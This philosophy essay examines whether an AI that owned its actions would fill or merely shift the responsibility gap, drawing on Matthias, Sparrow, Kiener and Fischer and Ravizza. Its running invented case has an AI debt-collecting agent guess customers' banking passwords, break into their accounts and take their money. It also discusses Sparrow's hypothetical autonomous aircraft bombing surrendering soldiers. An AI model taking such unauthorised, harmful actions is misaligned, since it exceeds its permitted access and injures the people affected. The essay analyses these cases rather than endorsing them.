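# Whether an AI that owned its actions would close the responsibility gap or shift it

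## The question, and the kinds of responsibility it involves

A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for holding someone responsible, but no one can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Neither thought it made sense to blame the machine. But suppose an AI met the conditions that philosophers set for responsible people: it responded to reasons, saw its actions as its own and saw itself as fairly answerable for them. The AI might then be the missing responsible party, but it might also become a convenient target for blame that belongs to the people who built and used it.

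An invented case helps separate the issues. A developer builds an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks by sending email, running code and using websites. The developer tests it at length and finds nothing alarming. A firm, the deployer, puts the agent into service. A clerk in the firm's accounts department, the user, asks it to recover the payments that customers owe, which is a lawful goal. The agent sends reminders, and some customers ignore them. It then works out those customers' online banking passwords from details in the firm's files, logs in to their accounts and transfers the money. One customer's rent payment bounces as a result. No one at the developer or the firm had foreseen that the agent would collect debts this way.

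How large the gap is here depends on how much blame people can fairly bear. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, take over a definition from Köhler, Roughley and Sauer on which a gap can be partial. It may seem fitting to hold someone to account to some degree D, while every available candidate fairly bears less than D. Perhaps the firm deserves some criticism for the access it gave the agent, but not as much as a burglary of bank accounts would normally attract. On one view, an agent that was responsible in its own right would make up the difference and leave the firm's share where it was. On the rival view the firm's share would shrink, because there would now be someone else to point at. (Nobody can measure D, of course. It only marks the difference between adding to a total and dividing it up.)

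The shrinking could be deliberate. Responsibility laundering means naming the AI as the responsible party so that responsible people or companies escape blame or cost. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, warn that talk of transferring moral responsibility to AI could serve that purpose. They call such talk illegitimate because, in their view, AI systems are not moral agents. That reason would not apply to an AI that was a moral agent, but the temptation to launder responsibility would remain. Responsibility can also be diluted without bad faith, because each party's share falls when another party is added. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the danger that responsibility for autonomous agents becomes so diffuse that it has little force.

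Air Canada has already tried a limited version of the firm's defence and failed. A chatbot on its website promised a customer a bereavement refund that the airline's policy did not allow. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the tribunal member who heard the dispute described the airline as arguing that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The member rejected this argument and held the airline to the refund. The ruling did not require anyone to assume that the chatbot was a responsible agent, so it leaves open whether the defence would be stronger if the chatbot were one.

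### Five senses of "responsible"

To be causally responsible for a harm is only to be among its causes. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this generous test, the agent's logins caused the customers' losses, and so did the developer's release of the agent, the clerk's instruction and the bank's acceptance of guessable passwords. The customers' late payment was also a cause, though it would be wrong to blame them for the break-in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives a simpler example, in which a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

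Attributability is a closer tie than causation. An action is attributable to an agent when it reflects that agent's own aims or judgment. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank robbery. A driver who has a seizure and crashes into the bank, giving a thief his chance, is merely a cause. If a child helps the thief on purpose, thinking it is a game, the help is attributable to the child. In the bank-account case, an agent that opened the accounts because of a corrupted data file would resemble the driver. The agent as described logged in because that would bring in the money, so the break-in looks attributable to it, at least if whatever steers a piece of software can count as an aim. The firm is also a cause of the break-in, but the break-in doesn't reflect anything the firm wanted.

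Someone is answerable when others can properly ask them for their reasons. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, explains this as being open, in principle, to demands for justification. We can ask a man to explain why he is short, but not to justify it, because he has no reasons for being short. The customers can certainly demand a justification from the firm, and the firm may have a good one. For example, it may be able to show that it studied the developer's tests and gave the agent only the access that debt collection seemed to need. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which is about the people who oversee such systems, treats blame as a further step that is appropriate only if the answer fails. So the firm can be answerable without being to blame. On Smith's account, though, the firm answers for its own judgment in deploying the agent,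 because the choice to enter the accounts was not the firm's judgment. The customers may feel that this doesn't answer their question.

Accountability involves blame, sanctions and demands for amends. It normally requires that the agent fell short of a duty or standard others could reasonably expect it to meet. The philosopher Susan Wolf's example of JoJo shows how an act can be attributable to someone without that person being accountable for it. JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to become one himself. He tortures people because he wants to, and he is happy to be a man who wants to. His cruelty is attributable to him, but Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible for it, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong. An AI agent would be in much the same position if it could state its reasons for entering the accounts but could not grasp why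 the customers had any complaint.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. Employers can owe damages for wrongs their employees commit, and some regulatory offences require no guilty state of mind. If a rule of that sort covered AI agents, the firm would owe the customers compensation however careful it had been. Blame can also exist without liability. If an executive at the firm hears about the bounced rent payment and laughs, her contempt is blameworthy, but no court will fine her for it. She is accountable for the laugh, even though she may have had no part in causing the break-in.

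These kinds of responsibility are not entirely separate. Porter and colleagues take a causal contribution to be necessary for both moral responsibility and liability, with some complications where one party is liable for another's wrongs, and they treat attributability as necessary for accountability. Philosophers also disagree about how many kinds of moral responsibility there are. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues for three distinct conceptions. He gives the example of a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her love reflects on who she is but rests on no reasons she could offer, so it is attributable to her but she is not answerable for it. Smith, replying under the same title, doubts the example, arguing that the years the mother spent with her son give her reasons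 of a kind, even if other reasons outweigh them. Smith concludes that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that accountability is just answerability where someone has violated an obligation to others.

If Smith is right, an AI that was answerable for the break-in and had violated an obligation to the customers would already be open to moral criticism. If Shoemaker is right, accountability requires more, and an AI might have to give its reasons without being an appropriate target for blame. The people harmed would then have an explanation from the AI but no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow for such results by distinguishing four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. An AI that filled the gap in culpability could leave the others open.

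### Control, knowledge and resentment

Most accounts of moral responsibility include two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates with an accident. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. The control condition concerns whether John had suitable control over what he did. The knowledge condition concerns whether he knew, or should have known, what might happen. If he mistook the button for a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him, unless it was his own fault because he had thrown away the instruction booklet or ignored a warning sign above the button.

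How much it matters that no one foresaw the agent's method depends on how specific the required belief is. Some philosophers think John must have believed that an event of exactly this kind might follow, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The stricter requirement probably excuses both the firm and the developer. The looser one may not, since a company that gives a program its customers' personal details and tells it to bring in money has some reason to expect trouble, even if it could not have guessed what kind. Most versions of the condition also require only that the outcome was reasonably foreseeable, and nothing in the case so far rules that out.

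Control raises a similar difficulty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that responsibility gaps arise because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of an AI agent's behaviour, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. But complete control is a very demanding standard. A restaurant owner does not have it over the cook, and can still be at fault for hiring a cook who poisons people. It is harder to say what kind of control responsibility requires. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give an influential answer, guidance control, which does not require that the agent could have acted differently.

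A different approach, taken in Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), starts from how people respond to one another with what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. People resent an injury done out of contempt far more than the same injury done by accident, because they resent the ill will or disregard behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to show that resentment is out of place. An excuse, such as that she did not mean it or could not have known, leaves the person's standing as a responsible agent intact. An exemption shows that the person, such as a very young child, is not someone from whom others can reasonably demand regard. Strawson thought that people take an "objective attitude" to exempt agents and see them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

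Those two pleas together produce the gap. The firm and the developer offer the excuses that they had too little control and could not have known. The AI is exempt because, on the usual view, it is not the sort of thing that owes anyone regard. An AI that owned its actions might lose the exemption, but that alone would not make the firm's excuses any better or worse. Anyone who thinks the firm would then be less to blame has to explain why.

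### What "owning" an action means

In this debate, owning one's agency means standing behind one's actions as their source. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a family of theories in nearly the same words. On these theories, a responsible person approves of the desires that move her, or stands behind them, rather than merely acting on the strongest one. Someone acting under hypnosis does not own what she does in this sense, even though her own body performs the movements.

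Political philosophers use "self-ownership" to mean property rights in one's own body and labour, which is independent of owning one's actions. The developer could own every copy of the agent and be free to sell it or switch it off, and the agent could still stand behind its decision to enter the accounts. A law that gave AI systems property rights in themselves would not make any of them the source of its actions in the sense that matters for blame. Owning an action is also different from owning up to it. If the agent printed "I take full responsibility" after the break-in, that would be an apology, but it would not show that the agent owned the action, because the firm could have written the sentence into its instructions beforehand.

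### Being responsible, being treated as responsible and being liable

One can claim that an AI is responsible, that people treat it as responsible, or that the law makes it liable. Each claim can be true while the other two are false.

Whether an AI *is* responsible depends on what responsibility requires and on what the AI is like. Porter and colleagues reported in 2023 that, on the standard view, an AI is simply not responsible. Supporters of this view variously argued that machines lack sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act from reasons of their own. Most writers who recognised some kind of artificial moral agent still did not call it morally responsible.

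Psychologists find that people do blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment based on publicised AI failures. When a story involved a moral violation, people judged the AI's conduct to be more wrong, but they did not judge the company, its programmers or the users more harshly. People can be mistaken, so such findings don't show that the blame is fitting. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) points out that anger at a car for breaking down is unfitting, then raises the question of whether anger at an AI system is any different.

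On one reading of Strawson, people are responsible only because there is a practice of holding them responsible, and there is no independent fact for the practice to get right or wrong. If that were true, enough sincere resentment of AI agents might make them responsible. Fischer and Ravizza object that this would put any community's practices beyond criticism. R. Jay Wallace accepts that facts about responsibility depend on human practices, but argues that those practices contain a commitment to fairness, and that people can criticise particular acts of blame by that standard. On Wallace's view, a crowd of customers cursing the agent would not settle whether it deserved the curses.

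Legal liability depends on rules that legislators and judges can change. At present AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot hold rights or duties or owe damages. An AI agent at work generally acts for some legal person, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists who that person is as the first thing a court must be able to establish about each of the agent's acts. In the bank-account case, that person is the firm. A legislature could grant AI agents legal personhood without first settling any question in moral philosophy. Companies have long been legal persons, and philosophers still argue about whether a company is a moral agent. The firm's lawyer therefore has to cite a rule of law to show that the firm owes nothing because the agent acted on its own judgment.

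## How learning machines are said to leave no one responsible

### Losing control of a machine that learns

People already divide responsibility for ordinary machines between the owner and the manufacturer. If a candle sets fire to its owner's house, the owner is responsible if it was burning normally, and the manufacturer is responsible if it exploded. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, explains this division by who has control. A manufacturer's specification, such as an operating manual, describes what the machine will do in normal use. (A candle has no manual, but everyone knows roughly what one would contain.) An operator who has the specification can predict what the machine will do and use it as she decides, so control and responsibility pass to her. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

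A machine that learns in use upsets this arrangement, because no one can write down in advance everything it will do. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was, and steers around ground that resembles the difficult parts. It drives into a hole, although the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was suitable and free of coding errors, and that the vehicle chose its route partly from experience it gathered after landing. Matthias concludes that neither had enough control to be responsible for the loss.

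The programmer may have been unable to remove the error, as Matthias's example of a lift shows. The lift learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error, and one day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an expensive meeting. A lift that never tried anything new could not adapt when, say, a week-long conference fills one floor, so some bad trials are unavoidable in a lift that learns. Matthias adds that developers cannot inspect a neural network to find out what it has or hasn't learned, and can only test it. This second point matters more for the debt-collecting agent, which may have learned nothing since its release. Its developer tested it at length, but the tests didn't establish how it would behave in other situations.

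*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that learning makes a system very hard, and sometimes impossible, for people to control and predict. The second is that a person can be responsible for what the system does only if people can control and predict it sufficiently. Few would dispute the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the second, and especially on what counts as "sufficiently". Matthias grants in a footnote that statistics can predict how well learning lifts perform overall, but he dismisses such figures as no guarantee against error and therefore no help with responsibility. That seems too quick, because surgeons and drug companies can't guarantee against error either, and people judge them by the risks they knew about and what they did to reduce them. In another footnote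 Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning of their dangers, which he calls "a different point" but his critics treat as the main one.

### Too autonomous for its makers to answer for

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a machine that does wrong on purpose, rather than by mistake like the lift that strands an executive. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It identified them correctly, and its orders were clear. It also had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged instead. He thinks the question must have an answer, because an army that kills people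 without anyone being responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, responsibility moves to whoever launches it anyway, much as Matthias's manual moves it to the operator. A system that learns can also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

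The commanding officer seems a better candidate, but Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible. Officers who order long-range artillery fire are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But armies want autonomous weapons because these weapons can select their own targets, which a shell can't do. If the aircraft really chose to bomb the column, the officer's orders influenced the choice without determining it. Sparrow also rules out the aircraft itself, because punishment requires suffering and he finds it hard to imagine a machine that suffers.

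Sparrow uses child soldiers to show how a killer and the adults who sent him could all escape responsibility. A child whom a commander sends to kill someone makes his own decisions and may decide not to do it. The commander therefore doesn't fully control him, even if the child kills more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. But the child isn't responsible either, because he is too young to understand the full moral weight of killing. Sparrow places such agents in a middle region between things with little or no autonomy, such as artillery shells, and full moral agents. People who use artillery shells are responsible for what the shells do, and full moral agents are responsible for themselves. A system in the middle has enough aims and judgment of its own that its makers are no longer responsible for what it does, but not enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow expects military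 robots to enter this region easily and doubts that they will ever become full moral agents.

An AI that owned its actions would be outside the region where Sparrow thinks no one is responsible. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) describe agents in that region as lacking skill in weighing reasons and "self-ownership", by which they seem to mean something close to choosing one's own ends. Sparrow would require more for a machine to leave the region, since its suffering would also have to move people as human suffering does. He points out that losing such robots in battle would be as bad as losing soldiers, even though the robots were built to spare soldiers.

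Whether a machine has crossed the upper boundary depends on what the machine is like. The lower boundary, where people stop being responsible, must depend partly on what those people knew, what they could have checked, and why they went ahead. If people remain fully responsible however sophisticated the machine becomes, no gap opens between the boundaries for a responsible AI to fill. Critics of the gap mostly dispute the lower boundary.

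### Responsibility for taking the risk

Simpson and Müller think that Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers counts against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in and around northern Uganda and armed them. Simpson and Müller hold that Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the people those children killed. This does not depend on Kony's evil purposes. An adult who gives a learner the car keys and lets him drive alone is negligent, even if the learner was nearly competent. They accept that some killings do fall into the kind of gap Sparrow describes. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Unlike Kony's child soldiers, they had not been armed or sent anywhere by an adult, and if their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, no one was fully responsible for it.

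Philosophers call this kind of reply tracing. It traces responsibility for something a person could not control back to an earlier choice she could control. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He cannot control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk when he got in. They argue that the same goes for the owner of a self-driving car and for an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon. Neither can predict when an accident will happen, but both know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident can happen. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar point about the control condition, arguing that a commander who cannot control the harm an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk of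 that harm.

Lauwaert and Oimann concede that there may be a gap after all if no one could have foreseen the consequences. Whether this excuses the firm in the bank-account case depends on how specific the foresight has to be. Once the first break-in of this kind is public, later firms can hardly claim that they couldn't have foreseen another, so a gap that depends on surprise should shrink as people gain experience with the machines.

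However, a person can foresee a risk without being wrong to take it. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI with a better record than he has classifies it as benign with high confidence. He may have disagreed with the AI several times before and been wrong. He defers to it, no one recommends a biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer. It is easy to trace the death to his decision to defer, but he arguably should have deferred, because the AI was more accurate than he was. Tracing the death to that decision therefore does not show that he was at fault.

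Tracing works better when people make the real decision themselves and hand over only the labour to a machine. Lang and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, in which clinicians use an AI to allocate scarce hospital resources by a weighted lottery. The clinicians are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. The case of the clerk who asked the agent to recover payments is different, because no one at the firm had decided to break into bank accounts.

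### When a risk is worth taking

The firm's fault, then, depends on whether the risk it took was acceptable. Simpson and Müller approach this through engineering, where a bridge has to reach a certain standard of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, no one is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough for such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

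A second example separates blame from compensation. Suppose an anti-malarial drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. A patient who hallucinates may have no one to blame, although the company knew the drug would make somebody hallucinate. Simpson and Müller still regard the company as responsible for the harm, and they allow that it may owe the patient compensation. They call this lack of anyone to blame a "blameworthiness gap", and they think a permissible technology can have one.

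Simpson and Müller would permit autonomous weapons that sometimes kill civilians, provided the weapons put the other side's civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and the risk is as low as is technologically feasible. A similar rule for the debt-collecting agent would compare it with human debt collectors, some of whom bully people and break the law. If the agent wronged customers less often than human collectors do, and no one could feasibly make it safer, the firm might not be to blame for the break-in. The firm would need evidence of this, but it has only the developer's tests, which revealed nothing alarming before the agent robbed people.

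One weakness of the comparison with the bridge is that a flood has no reasons, whereas the agent entered the accounts to bring in money. The firm may see the two events as equivalent, since each is a rare harm that happened despite proper care. But the customers will probably feel that someone wronged them, which people don't usually feel about a freak flood.

### Answers without blame

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that victims of AI are entitled to answers from many people. Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck, not carelessness. It would still be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, an acknowledgement of his part in the death and some assurance that he took care. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". It applies,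 regardless of fault, to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. The firm must therefore answer for the break-in itself, whereas on Smith's account it had to answer only for its own judgment in deploying the agent.

Almost everyone who works on an AI system has some obligation to guard against accidents, and Kiener holds people responsible for even small contributions to one. In one example, a car's software speeds it up in fog because the sensors have detected a brief clearing, while the owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the speed nor the tyres alone would have caused a crash, but together they do, and both the software's designer and the owner must answer for it. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The difficulty is then practical, because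 victims can't hold dozens of people answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI leaves victims with no one to turn to, but a weaker one to someone who wants to know who is to blame. The lorry driver is blameless, and holding more blameless people answerable doesn't make any of them guilty. Kiener sees the objection and tries to shift the burden of proof by asking what further blame would be for, once everyone involved has to answer and their answers have exposed any real fault. This seems fair for a car crash but is less convincing for Sparrow's bombing. The soldiers' families could hear a full and honest account from every engineer and officer and still feel that no one had answered for the decision to kill men who were surrendering.

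Perhaps nobody has to meet the families' demand, natural as it is. Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that where gaps do occur, people need not be very concerned about them. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some gaps are welcome. He means gaps in choices where moral demands conflict and every option sacrifices something important. A hospital short of beds may face such a choice, but a firm chasing late payments or an army deciding whether to bomb prisoners does not.

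Some of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a gap. Oimann and Tollon trace this to Tigard's sympathy with Strawson: if responsibility consists of flexible human practices, those practices can adapt to new machines. Oimann and Tollon sort seven writers by whether they think being responsible comes first and justifies holding someone responsible, or the practice of holding people responsible comes first. Sparrow is in the first group because he looks for capacities such as autonomy and control. Himmelreich is too, although he finds the control that Sparrow thinks is missing. Tigard is in the second group. None of the writers they read put practices first and also believed in the gap, which is unsurprising because anyone who puts practices first can treat a harm that the current practice doesn't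 cover as a reason to change it.

An AI that owned its actions would interest Sparrow's group because it might have the capacities that make an agent responsible. Tigard's group would ask how people should treat it and whether resenting it would be fitting. Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether the gap exists, but their grouping helps explain why writers on the two sides so rarely engage with one another.

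### Volunteering for responsibility

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that, if no one is otherwise responsible for what an army's autonomous robots do, a sufficiently senior officer or politician should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever happens. This agreement would be a condition of holding the post. They compare it to a patient's consent to an operation, by which the patient takes on some of the risks.

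But agreeing to accept blame doesn't make blame fitting. If the officer took every reasonable care, she is not at fault, and her earlier agreement doesn't change that. If she was careless, people can blame her without the agreement. Punishing her regardless of fault would be a form of strict criminal liability, which the law mostly keeps for minor offences with little stigma, unlike the killing of people who are trying to surrender.

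Kiener asks less of volunteers, arguing that suitably placed people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI has caused just by declaring that they are, much as people bind themselves by promising. They would then owe the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology and some effort to prevent a repeat. A blameless person can owe all of these, so the objection about fault doesn't apply. Critics doubt that anyone can create responsibility out of nothing by announcing it. Kiener replies that the volunteer was already strictly answerable, along with many others. Stepping forward gives the victims permission to turn to her without treating her unfairly.

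Lang and colleagues propose that people volunteer to take responsibility for medical AI. Clinicians and hospitals would take responsibility for explaining the AI's conclusions to patients and accounting for past harm, while programmers and their companies would do so for anticipating and correcting errors. But a clinician who can't tell why an AI called a tumour benign still won't know why after accepting responsibility for explaining it. Lang and colleagues also hold that people who decline to volunteer act wrongly but aren't blameworthy, which gives a firm that would rather avoid responsibility very little reason to volunteer.

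### Keeping human control

Another approach tries to prevent the gap. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that people can have "meaningful human control" of an AI system without steering it from moment to moment. As Lang and colleagues summarise it, the system's behaviour must track human interests and be traceable to people who understand how the system works and its moral significance.

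The debt-collecting agent fails the first condition because it served the firm's interest in being paid and disregarded the customers' interest in controlling their own money. It probably fails the second too, since the clerk didn't know how the agent worked and the developer may have known nothing about the firm's customers. A firm that uses such an agent has arguably done something wrong before any harm occurs, and people can blame the firm for that in the ordinary way.

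Sparrow doubts that human oversight will last, at least in war. Combat may become too fast for a person to approve each attack, enemies can disrupt the communications link, and an army that keeps humans involved may lose to one that doesn't. Even where a pilot makes the final decision, he may be choosing among icons that an AI has already marked as friend or foe. Matthias makes a similar point about a system that diagnoses lung cancer, which is most useful in places with no experienced pathologist to check it.

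These are mainly objections to having a human approve every decision. People can design a system to track the right interests, and restrict it to users who understand it, without keeping up with its decisions in real time. It is less clear whether developers can do this reliably. If they cannot, that is a reason to limit what the system may do, for example by giving a debt-collecting agent access only to email.

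### What remains for an AI to be responsible for

If the developer or the firm was careless, there is someone to blame for the break-in, and at most a small responsibility gap. If both took every reasonable precaution, they still have to explain themselves, try to put things right with the customers and make sure the agent doesn't do it again. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, human beings can bear moral accountability and active responsibility without being at fault, but they can't bear culpability that way, so no human being is to blame for the choice to enter the accounts.

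That leaves a gap only if the break-in seems to call for blame. If the agent is just a more complicated version of Matthias's lift, the customers have suffered an accident, and their wish to blame someone for the choice is as misplaced as it would be after the flood. If the agent owned its choice, it wronged them. Culpability is missing only between these two cases, when an agent is enough like a wrongdoer that blame seems called for but not enough like one to deserve it, as with the boys who killed James Bulger. An AI could take on that blame only by meeting the conditions for owning what it did.

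## What it takes to own one's actions

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the conditions for owning one's actions in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), with human beings in mind. They argue that a person is responsible for an action only if she has guidance control of it, which means that the action comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. In *Precis of My Way* (2010), Fischer explains that by "mechanism" he means roughly a "way" of coming to act, such as ordinary deliberation or acting under hypnosis. Guidance control covers only the control condition for responsibility, so the knowledge condition still applies separately.

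### Control without alternatives

To illustrate guidance control, Fischer imagines driving a car. He turns the wheel and the car goes right, as he intended. Unknown to him, a fault in the steering would have sent the car right even if he had tried to turn left. He never tries, so the fault plays no part, and he steers as he would have steered a working car. He lacks what Fischer calls "regulative control", the power to make the car go elsewhere, but he still guides the car. If he had steered it at a pedestrian, the hidden fault would hardly excuse him.

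He could at least have tried to turn left, though, and some philosophers think this makes him responsible. Examples that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 remove even that possibility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo for his own reasons. A demon named Jerry Garcia wants him to play, and will manipulate him into playing at the first sign that he won't. Zappa shows no such sign, so the demon does nothing. Zappa seems responsible for playing, although he couldn't have done anything else. If so, people might be responsible even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Fischer counts this in the theory's favour, because he doesn't think our responsibility should depend on whether physicists find that the laws of nature carry probabilities of 100% or 99%.

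The demon example also shows why Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism and not the whole person. Suppose Jimi Hendrix asked Zappa to put down the banjo and play guitar. Zappa would want to, but the demon would prevent it, so Zappa couldn't respond to the request. The deliberation that actually led him to play the banjo would have responded if the demon had left it alone. The test is therefore to hold that deliberation fixed, imagine he had other reasons, and ask what he would have done.

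Harms are usually consequences of actions, and the theory has further requirements for consequences. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) explains them using the case of a woman who shoots a mayor. She has guidance control of his dying from her bullet if she has guidance control of the shot and can reasonably be expected to believe that it may kill him. She has guidance control of the bare fact that he is dead, however he died, only if that outcome depends on what she did, leaving aside other possible causes that never came into play. Gunnar Björnsson's example of a lake raises a problem for this last requirement. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour some of a substance into the lake, and any two of the amounts would be enough to poison the water. None of them could have saved the lake by holding back, so the requirement seems to excuse all three. Van de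 Poel and Sand suggest that it might be enough if a person's act would make a difference in some possible scenario, such as one where only one of the others pours. They accept that this condition may be too weak.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

People can fail to recognise a reason, or recognise it and not act on it. Fischer and Ravizza therefore divide reasons-responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. They require receptivity to be regular, meaning that the reasons a person would recognise form an intelligible pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral. Reactivity can be much weaker. It requires only one possible scenario in which the same mechanism is at work, the person has a sufficient reason to do something else, and she does it for that reason.

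The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a survey of theories on which responsibility is compatible with determinism, has an example that shows how the two tests work. Matilda is waltzing at a dance when she hears that her mother has had a serious accident and needs her. She keeps dancing, saying that she really ought to go and help but is having too much fun.

To test her receptivity, we keep her ordinary deliberation fixed and vary the reasons. Matilda needs money, so she would see an offer of $1,000 as a good reason to stop dancing. She must then see $1,001 as a good reason too, because if she thought only $1,000 was worth stopping for, her grasp of reasons would be too strange for her to pass. She must also recognise some moral reasons, and she does, since she admits that she ought to help her mother. To test her reactivity, we ask whether at least one sufficient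 reason would make her stop dancing. The $1,000 would, so she passes this test too. Matilda therefore has a reasons-responsive mechanism, even though she ignored the best reason she had.

If responsibility required people to act on every sufficient reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible, because such people see a sufficient reason to stop and carry on anyway. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require little reactivity, the capacity to act on reasons. They require more receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, because someone who recognises one reason may not recognise others. A person may understand money perfectly well and have no idea why an injured mother matters. Fischer and Ravizza think reactivity, by contrast, is "all of a piece": a mechanism that can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. On this view, since Matilda would have left for $1,000, she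 could have left for her mother.

That last claim is doubtful. A man might recognise moral reasons even though only money could ever move him. He would pass both tests, since the reason he acts on need not be a moral one, but it is far from obvious that he could have acted on the moral reasons he saw. Michael McKenna and Paul Russell raise a related difficulty about determinism. If the past and the laws of nature fixed Matilda's choice, she would make the same choice again in exactly the same situation. The evidence that she can react to reasons then comes from reasons like the $1,000, and never from the one people blame her for ignoring. This difficulty seems less damaging, because people also rely on the fact that a man swims on other days to conclude that he could have saved a child he watched drown.

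Alfred Mele's example of Fred is harder to answer. Fred is so afraid of leaving his house that he hasn't gone out for ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding. He would have left if the house had been on fire, because he is even more afraid of fires. So he passes the reactivity test, and the theory makes him responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that he is responsible but deny that this makes him blameworthy. They want to distinguish Fred, whose fear is strong but not irresistible, from someone whose urges are irresistible or whose brain another person is controlling.

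There is such a difference, but "responsible" is an odd word for it. In their book, Fischer and Ravizza adopt as a working hypothesis P. F. Strawson's view that being responsible means being an appropriate target of resentment and similar attitudes. It is hard to see what makes Fred an appropriate target if nobody ought to resent him. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) was open to requiring more reactivity, though he did not say how much more, so that a readiness to flee a burning house might not be enough.

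### Making the mechanism one's own

A mechanism can respond to reasons without belonging to the person who acts from it. A hypnotist or a neurosurgeon could secretly produce deliberation that responded to reasons perfectly well. Fischer mentions *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which the victim of secret mind control acts on reasoning that isn't his own. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add the ownership condition, which has three parts:

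- The person sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in the sense that her choices and actions have effects in the world.
- She accepts that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes because of how she uses this power.
- She holds both of these views on the basis of appropriate evidence.

People normally come to satisfy this condition as children, through moral education. A small boy knocks over his sister's tower of blocks and notices that his hand did it. She is furious, and his parents are cross. After enough episodes like this, including some in which she wrecks his tower, he comes to think that people can fairly be angry with him for what he does. Fischer and Ravizza call this process "taking responsibility". The boy must actually hold these beliefs, not just recite them.

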